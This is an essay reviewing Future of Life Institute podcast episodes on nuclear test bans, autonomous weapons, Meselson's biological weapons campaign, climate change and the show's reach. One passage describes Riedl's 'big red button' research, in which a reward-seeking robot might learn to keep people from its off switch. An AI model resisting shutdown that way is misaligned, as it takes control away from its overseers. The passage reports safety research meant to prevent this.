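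Lewis was suspicious of accusations that got smaller every time the monitoring got better. He recalled that in 1997 the US government had accused Russia of a test that turned out to be an undersea earthquake. That was a good reason for doubt, but a network that can't detect such small experiments can't clear Russia either. He and Bell argued more convincingly that the treaty, once in force, would let the United States request an inspection. Bell added that a ban favors the United States, which has more data from past tests than anyone else. If Washington resumed testing, every rival would too, and could catch up. Nobody on the program spoke for the other side, and Lewis compared the accusers to clowns.

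Their worry about Washington was justified. In May 2020, in Arms Control Wonk's *Renewed Nuclear Testing in… the U.S.?*, Lewis discussed a newspaper report that Trump administration officials had considered a test. Russia withdrew its ratification of the test ban treaty in 2023. In October 2025, Trump ordered American testing to resume, although his energy secretary soon said the plans didn't include nuclear explosions. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Arms Control Wonk noted that a US official also accused China of low-yield tests, including one on June 22, 2020. The official alleged that these tests were "decoupled," meaning set off in a large underground cavity to muffle the shaking. As of February 2026, North Korea was still the only country known to have exploded a nuclear device this century.

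### Killer robots

Conn's guests wanted to control nuclear weapons that already existed, while those in the Future of Life Institute's *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate* (2018) discussed whether to ban autonomous weapons before armies had them. Scharre, the first of the six, stressed that an autonomous weapon searches for its own targets. Israel's Harpy, a drone that hunts for radars, therefore counts as one, but a homing missile doesn't, because a person has already chosen its target.

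Conn had covered the subject before, in an episode with Heather Roff and Peter Asaro, and would do so again in one with four experts. The 2018 program gave the fullest range of arguments for a ban:

- Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, said that today's machines can't reliably tell soldiers from civilians. More capable ones would bring other dangers, because they would be cheap and nobody could easily trace an attack to its source.
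- Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch argued that once such weapons exist, dictators will get them, so a rule that limited them to certain uses would fail.
- Asaro pointed to a gap in the law. Proving a war crime usually means proving intent, and a commander who suspected that a machine would massacre a village could send it there and deny having meant any harm. He also thought that killing someone requires reasons, which a machine following rules doesn't have.

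Richard Moyes of Article 36, who had helped introduce the phrase "meaningful human control," offered a way to turn these objections into a rule. A person who presses a button whenever a prompt appears on a screen is technically in control, but understands nothing about the decision. Moyes wanted limits on how large an area a weapon may search and for how long, so that a commander could foresee what it was likely to hit. Scharre couldn't say where to set such limits. One minute over one square kilometer is clearly different from eight hours over a thousand, but a sensible limit for tanks in a city would make no sense for submarines.

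Scharre doubted that a ban would work. He had studied past attempts to ban weapons, going back to ancient Indian rules on poisoned arrows, and found that successful bans tend to draw a clear line and cover weapons that are more horrible than useful. Most of these bans came from great powers worried about their own security. Campaigners had succeeded with landmines by pointing to people who were losing limbs every day, but the victims of autonomous weapons were still hypothetical. He thought diplomats should have first discussed what role humans ought to play, because many governments had opposed a treaty before they knew what would be in it.

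Docherty's main precedent was the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which governments agreed to before armies had used the lasers. The precedent is valid, but by Scharre's criteria that ban was easier to reach because blinding lasers are easy to identify and few generals needed them. Conn asked Docherty about Scharre's distinction between security treaties and humanitarian ones, and Docherty answered that both motives applied. This was one of the few times on the show that a guest had to respond to another guest's argument. Conn also told Scharre that she supported a ban, and at the end she asked listeners to sign FLI's pledge.

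Mary Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, said governments could negotiate a treaty in 2019 if they agreed to start, but they didn't. The forum in Geneva works by consensus, and the United States, Russia and Israel were already resisting. By the end of 2025, negotiators there had a draft text but had not agreed to make it a treaty, and their mandate ran until a review conference in November 2026.

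### How one ban happened

Conn and Tegmark looked for a more encouraging precedent in *From DNA to Banning Biological Weapons With Matthew Meselson and Max Tegmark* (2019). Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had spent a summer in the 1960s at the US arms control agency. On a visit to Fort Detrick, the Army's biological weapons center, he saw a seven-story building with false windows and asked what it was for. His guide said it was for making anthrax, which was much cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson soon realized that the low cost was a reason to stop, because the United States could afford expensive weapons of mass destruction and had no interest in helping to invent ones that anybody could afford.

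Meselson planned his campaign like an experiment. Only the president could end the program, so the president's advisers had to favor ending it. Meselson studied until he knew more than the program's defenders and could out-argue them in public. An editor at the *Washington Post* gave him the names of about 30 science journalists, and articles appeared around the country. He wrote papers for Henry Kissinger, a former neighbor at Harvard, in which he made the best case for and against every option instead of telling the president what to do. None of the armed services really wanted the weapons, which helped. The Air Force couldn't calculate how many planes it would need, and the Army worried about infecting its own soldiers.

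President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969. A reporter then asked about toxins, the poisons that living things produce, and Kissinger had to ask what they were. One proposal would have given up toxins made by bacteria but kept the same chemicals if a laboratory synthesized them. Meselson wrote a paper against this, borrowing a newspaper editorial's question about how the president could renounce typhoid "only to embrace Botulism." According to Meselson, Kissinger later said that this line decided the matter because it was about the president's credibility. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* also credits Meselson with the toxin decision, but it accompanies another interview with him, so it is not independent confirmation. Britain proposed the broader Biological Weapons Convention, which bans producing and possessing the weapons as well as using them.

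Tegmark asked what this meant for autonomous weapons. Meselson was cautious. He said that poison and disease are a clear break from older ways of fighting, but that there is a continuous progression from fists and arrows to bullets, drones and perhaps robots, which interested the American military. He was more helpful on verification, saying that inspectors don't have to find every hidden weapon, because a government takes a large risk by cheating if finding even one brings a heavy penalty.

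The second part, *Anthrax, Agent Orange, and Yellow Rain With Matthew Meselson and Max Tegmark*, covered Meselson's investigations, one of which seriously weakens that argument. In 1979, anthrax killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, an explanation Meselson once thought plausible. In 1992, he and his colleagues mapped where the victims had been and found that most were in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory. The Soviet Union had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no routine inspections, in 1975, but kept making biological weapons despite the risk of being caught.

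In the opposite case, "yellow rain", the US government accused the Soviet Union and its allies in 1981 of spraying toxins on villagers in Southeast Asia, partly because of yellow spots on leaves and rocks. Meselson and other scientists found that the spots were bee droppings full of digested pollen. In Thailand, Meselson and the bee expert Thomas Seeley saw swarms of bees release showers of droppings in flight. Digital Watch's *Fireside chat with Dr Matthew Meselson* describes the claims as debunked, although the US government never formally withdrew them. The third investigation concerned the herbicides that American forces sprayed in Vietnam.

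Conn's other main biology episode, "Governing Biotechnology, From Avian Flu to Genetically-Modified Babies," came out on November 30, 2018. Her guest was Catherine Rhodes of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Days earlier, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. The flu controversy dated from 2011, when two laboratories revealed that they had altered a deadly bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. In both cases, the main public argument began after the scientists had done the work. Meselson had faced a simpler problem, because one government owned the program he wanted to stop and one person could end it.

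### Climate change and *Not Cool*

In August 2019, Conn discussed whether climate change is an existential threat with Simon Beard and Haydn Belfield, also from CSER. According to CSER's *Climate Crisis as an Existential Threat* (2019), they argued that treating it as one might make sense despite the many unknowns. They considered how warming could damage the systems that civilization depends on, rather than whether heat alone could kill everyone. They discussed a "global systems death spiral," in which environmental damage weakens societies and weakened societies do more damage, and the "rungless ladder." In the version their colleague Luke Kemp published that year, civilization climbs a ladder whose rungs fall away behind it, so a slip that was once survivable becomes fatal. These ideas make catastrophe easier to imagine but provide no estimate of its likelihood.

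By then Conn was well into a bigger project, a series of climate interviews. She had felt overwhelmed by climate news that spring and planned to interview five or six scientists, mostly in May. She ended up with 26 episodes and 31 experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Not Cool Epilogue* (2019). The institute's website lists 27 episodes, possibly because it counts either the trailer or the epilogue but not both.

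Kumar (2019) announced in the *FLI September, 2019 Newsletter* that episodes would come out every Tuesday and Thursday. The first nine covered misinformation, climate models, tipping points, adaptation, infrastructure, geoengineering, national security, government policy and communication. Later ones dealt with extreme weather, and FLI also planned programs on the oceans, economics, health and machine learning. Robock came back to talk about geoengineering. Toon returned in episode 23 to discuss nuclear winter again and, according to the Future of Life Institute, explained why modern building materials would make it worse.

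The next episode, CSER's *Ellen Quigley and Natalie Jones on defunding the fossil fuel industry* (2019), lists divestment, or selling shares in fossil fuel companies, among its topics, along with the reasons it isn't enough. When one investor sells existing shares, another buys them, and the company loses no money. A bank that refuses a new loan, however, can stop a project. The guests also discussed universal ownership, the idea that a large pension fund owns a piece of nearly the whole economy, so it loses money when one company harms the others. Such a fund can't avoid losses from climate change by selling its oil shares. Jones hoped that investors and banks could also take away the industry's "moral license to operate," which would make it easier for governments to act.

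In the epilogue, Conn said that one of her two credit unions supported fossil fuels and that she would move her money out of it. She also promised to drive less, get an electric bike, eat less meat, keep cutting her consumption and buy carbon offsets for flights she couldn't avoid. In the Future of Life Institute's *Not Cool Prologue* (2019), she had said that with climate change, unlike AI or nuclear weapons, anyone could start having a meaningful impact on their own carbon footprint. People can shrink their own footprints, but one person's emissions make almost no difference to the climate. By the end she put more weight on politics, saying that alternatives to most fossil fuel technologies already existed but the political will to use them was missing. Her wind-powered electricity and curbside composting were available only because her utility and her town had decided to offer them.

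## What part did the podcast play in FLI's outreach, and who heard it?

Conn's climate series encouraged listeners to change their habits, and several of her weapons episodes included appeals for them to help change international law. These episodes came out around the same time as FLI campaigns on the same subjects, which Conn also worked on.

| Event | Episode |
|---|---|
| March 27, 2017: FLI delivers a scientists' letter to the UN talks on a nuclear ban | February 28, 2017: Beatrice Fihn and Susi Snyder |
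| June 2017: FLI shows the UN delegates a video | June 1, 2017: scientists and politicians who support the ban |
| July 7, 2017: the UN adopts the treaty | June 30, 2017: Richard Moyes and Miriam Struyk |
| July 2018: FLI announces its pledge against autonomous weapons | July 2018: six experts on killer robots |
| Spring 2019: UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva | April 2019: four supporters of a ban |

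### The nuclear ban

FLI began working with Fihn's organization, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), in early 2017, according to FLI's annual report for 2017, *Making a Difference*. FLI also collected scientists' signatures for an open letter supporting the negotiations. The letter had more than 3,000 signatures, including those of 29 Nobel laureates, when FLI delivered it, according to the *FLI March, 2017 Newsletter* (Future of Life Institute, 2017). Kumar (2017) gave a total of more than 3,700 in the *FLI June, 2017 Newsletter*.

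A month before the delivery, in the Future of Life Institute's *UN Nuclear Weapons Ban with Beatrice Fihn and Susi Snyder* (2017), Conn asked what a ban could achieve if the United States and Russia refused to sign. Snyder answered that most nuclear-armed countries use private contractors to modernize their weapons, and that these contractors need banks, many of which are based in countries that might join the treaty. She said a treaty would give those banks a clear reason to stop lending. Fihn added that the United States had never signed the landmine treaty but obeyed it almost everywhere outside Korea, and that the American company Textron was giving up cluster munitions, partly because financing had become difficult.

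Those precedents look weaker now. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and landmines in 2024, and five European members of NATO have left the landmine treaty. The nuclear ban took effect in January 2021, but no nuclear-armed country has joined it.

Late in the interview, Conn asked what her guests said to people who think the world still needs nuclear weapons. Snyder said she asks them when destroying a city would be legitimate, and that nobody has given her an answer. Conn didn't raise the usual argument that fear of retaliation has kept the great powers from fighting each other, which Fihn had already dismissed as part of a myth. Snyder twice asked listeners to donate, and thanked FLI for working with the campaign. According to a note above the transcript, interviews "do not necessarily represent FLI's opinions or views," but FLI and its guests had the same goal on this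 subject.

Conn asked harder questions in the next of these episodes, but they were about AI rather than the ban. The Future of Life Institute's *Creative AI with Mark Riedl & Scientists Support a Nuclear Ban* includes both the statements Conn had collected in support of the ban and an interview with Riedl, an AI researcher at Georgia Tech who wanted to teach machines common sense through stories. His team had many people describe the same ordinary event, such as eating at a restaurant, and kept the details most of them agreed on. Conn asked how the system would handle satire, or stories with a bad person as the hero. Riedl expected the ordinary stories to outnumber them.

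Riedl also worked on the "big red button" problem. A robot that gets rewards for working loses them when someone switches it off, so it might learn to keep people away from the switch. In his solution, pressing the button connects the robot's sensors and controls to a simulation, where it goes on working and collecting rewards while its real body stands still. Conn asked about cases where the person pressing the button is the dangerous one, and mentioned the German airliner that had flown into a mountain. Riedl said his research assumed that humans have the final say.

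When Conn talked to Moyes and Struyk, Struyk said the treaty was less than two weeks away. The UN adopted it by 122 votes to one, and ICAN won that year's Nobel Peace Prize. In December, Conn recalled sitting in "a sweltering room in New York City" that March while campaigners planned how to persuade the UN.

### Autonomous weapons

Moyes and Struyk also talked about autonomous weapons in the Future of Life Institute's *Banning Nuclear and Autonomous Weapons with Richard Moyes and Miriam Struyk* (2017), and here Conn did raise the other side's main argument, that machines might choose targets better than soldiers do and kill fewer civilians. Struyk replied that this argument came mainly from countries likely to have the weapons first, and asked how those countries would feel if someone used the weapons against their own soldiers. This casts doubt on their motives but doesn't show that they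 are wrong. Moyes gave a better answer, that nobody can sort people in a war into good and bad as neatly as the argument requires.

In November 2017, FLI and the AI researcher Stuart Russell released *Slaughterbots*, a seven-minute film about cheap drones that hunt people. Scharre wrote an article arguing that people shouldn't fear such drones, and Conn, Russell, Tegmark and Aguirre published a reply. Kumar (2018) recommended the reply to readers in *FLI January, 2018 Newsletter*. Conn still gave Scharre the first 37 minutes of the July 2018 podcast episode that promoted FLI's pledge. Kumar (2019) reported in *FLI December, 2018 Newsletter* that more than 240 companies and organizations and nearly 3,200 people had signed the pledge by the end of 2018. Conn spoke for FLI and the signers at the UN in August, and helped organize a meeting in Pretoria where delegates from 20 African countries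 discussed autonomous weapons and the nuclear ban.

The following spring she recorded the Future of Life Institute's *Why Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons* at the UN in Geneva, where, as she told listeners, she was representing FLI. All four guests wanted a ban:

- Emilia Javorsky, a physician, found it absurd that doctors insisted on human judgment when AI helps to treat patients, while governments considered removing it from decisions to kill. She was most afraid of weapons that pick out groups of people by their faces or where they live.
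- Ray Acheson of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom expected programmers' biases to end up in the weapons. Drone strikes already tended to treat every man of military age as a fighter, and facial recognition might misread people with autism.
- Rasha Abdul Rahim of Amnesty International talked about the police, whom the UN talks didn't cover. Human rights law lets police kill only to stop an imminent threat to life or of serious injury, and they have to try talking and milder force first. She doubted that a machine could do this.
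- Bonnie Docherty answered Conn's question about why anyone needs a ban if the weapons already break existing laws. A treaty would settle disputes over what those laws mean, she said, and could forbid developing the weapons as well as using them.

Abdul Rahim's argument added the most to what earlier episodes had covered. Docherty's question was the only real objection, and nobody on the program opposed a ban. Conn made much of the case for a ban herself, including Walsh's earlier point that attacks would be cheap and hard to trace. With so many arguments against the weapons, she said, she found it "a little bit mind boggling that people are still for them." On the episode's *FLI Podcast* web page, the Future of Life Institute lists 19 arguments for a ban and none against, then asks listeners which they find most convincing. Javorsky wanted governments to agree by the end of 2019 that such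 weapons should never exist. They didn't, and by December she was working on the issue for FLI.

### The president's book and the staff programs

Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, about what happens when machines outperform people at everything, came out in August 2017, and Conn interviewed him about it that month. The Future of Life Institute's *Life 3.0* (2017) is a shortened transcript of the interview. She asked about researchers who weren't worried and why anyone should plan for unlikely outcomes. Tegmark thought it "really boring" to argue about whether to worry when people could be working on safety, and said most of his colleagues didn't consider human-level AI unlikely. He was clearer on consciousness, arguing that a machine can be dangerous without being conscious, since someone running from a heat-seeking missile doesn't care whether it has feelings. But he said people ought to treat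 a household robot differently if it did have feelings.

HuffPost also published an interview by Conn about the book. MIT News, in its list of press coverage, describes Tegmark as speaking with "Ariel Conn of HuffPost" and doesn't mention that she worked for the institute he led.

In the year-end programs of 2016 and 2017, founders and staff described the work they were proudest of, much as they did in FLI's annual reports. In 2016 this included persuading the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, to keep its $1 billion portfolio out of companies that make nuclear weapons. Tegmark hoped that better relations between Trump and Putin might make 2017 the best year for nuclear weapons in a long time, but FLI's report on 2017 described a growing danger of nuclear war. Aguirre's comments about AI held up better. He said most people seemed to expect human-level AI in 30 or 50 years, but if it were eight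 years away, "we should be freaking out right now." Eight years later AI still couldn't do everything people can, but it was advancing fast enough to make 30 or 50 years seem too long an estimate.

FLI's *Beneficial AI and Existential Hope in 2018* (2017) covered the Asilomar conference, the nuclear ban, *Slaughterbots* and an award honoring Vasili Arkhipov, the Soviet naval officer who refused to approve a nuclear launch during the Cuban missile crisis. FLI also used it to announce new grants for AI safety research. Conn acknowledged "great debate" about whether anyone should develop autonomous weapons, then let her colleagues explain why they wanted a treaty.

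### Education or advocacy?

In the 2016 program, Chita-Tegmark said that information can change people's beliefs, attitudes and behavior, and that FLI hoped to create such changes. She saw education and persuasion as parts of the same job. The show's AI episodes were mostly education. Conn asked researchers to explain their work, followed up when something puzzled her, and often let them describe its limits. The episodes about treaties were mostly advocacy. They featured guests who ran campaigns, and they included requests for money, signatures or comments. Conn was open about which side she was on, so listeners could allow for that, but they didn't hear the case for nuclear deterrence because none of the 2017 episodes on the nuclear ban included anyone who defended it.

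### How many people listened

FLI reported in its 2018 annual report, also titled *Making a Difference*, that its two podcast series had 83,000 listens that year, nearly three times as many as in 2017. It didn't give separate figures for Conn's and Perry's series, explain what counted as a listen or estimate the number of listeners. FLI released 20 new episodes that year, so the average would be about 4,000 listens each, or fewer if the total includes older episodes.

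| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Podcast listens | Tens of thousands | 83,000 |
| Visitors to FLI's website | Nearly 1 million | Over 1 million |
| Views of Tegmark's TED talk | Not yet released | 1.2 million |
| Total views of *Slaughterbots* by year's end | About 60 million | About 70 million |

People spent more total time in 2018 watching *Slaughterbots* than listening to the podcast, although a podcast can hold someone's attention for much longer than a short film. Even if every listen had lasted an hour and each of the film's roughly 10 million new views only a minute, people would have spent twice as much time on the film. FLI's summaries of its outreach spending in both years mention the website but not the podcast, which was probably cheap to make.

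According to Kumar, the most popular episodes of 2018 were the one on killer robots and the interview with Martin Rees. For 2019, Kumar (2020), in *FLI December, 2019 Newsletter*, named "The Unexpected Side Effects of Climate Change" and "Applying AI Safety & Ethics Today." Perry, however, in that year's staff program, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Podcast* (2019), ranked *Life 3.0* first in the main series' history, followed by the existential hope episode of December 2018 and Beard and Belfield's climate episode of August 2019. If Perry was right, Beard and Belfield's episode would have been the most popular of 2019, but Kumar didn't list it. FLI didn't publish figures for single episodes that could settle the matter.

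The Irish Times recommended the show as "a fascinating podcast with great interviewees." It mentioned public attitudes to AI, killer robots and driverless cars, all subjects from Conn's years. The recommendation came after the handover, when the latest episode was Perry's conversation with Tegmark and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

Little is known about what ordinary listeners thought of Conn's episodes. Ratings in podcast apps cover the whole feed, and three of the reviews on the Future of Life Institute's podcast page praise Perry by name. Another praises an unnamed "science-smart interviewer". In September 2019, one of Perry's episodes linked to a four-minute listener survey, and the Harari episode linked to another, but the institute doesn't seem to have published any results. No substantial forum discussion of Conn's series from those years has turned up.

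### After Conn

Perry made the main series longer and more philosophical. His January 2021 interview with Fihn, *Beatrice Fihn on the Total Elimination of Nuclear Weapons*, ran more than 77 minutes, compared with 41 for Conn's episode, and included arguments for and against particular policies. FLI ended the separate AI Alignment Podcast in 2020.

Under Docker the show is weekly, and some interviews are longer still, such as one of almost an hour and a half with Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI. It has also become a show about AI. All 12 of the latest episodes on the podcast's website in mid-2026 dealt with AI, compared with 16 of Conn's 45. They covered chatbot companions, testing, forecasting and cancer research, with Javorsky as the guest on cancer. The show is still linked to FLI's campaigns. Aguirre came on to discuss *A Better Path for AI*, which argues for building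 tools instead of replacements for people, and Andrea Miotti of the campaign group Control AI called for a global ban on superintelligence after FLI published its own statement against unsafe superintelligence.

Conn's episodes are still easy to find. By June 2026 the feed had 269 episodes, going back to the first interview with Baum, and FLI's website still has many of the transcripts, although some are heavily edited. The date on a page can be much later than the recording. FLI posted the Fihn and Snyder interview a second time, without the transcript, on a page dated January 23, 2026, almost nine years after Conn recorded it.
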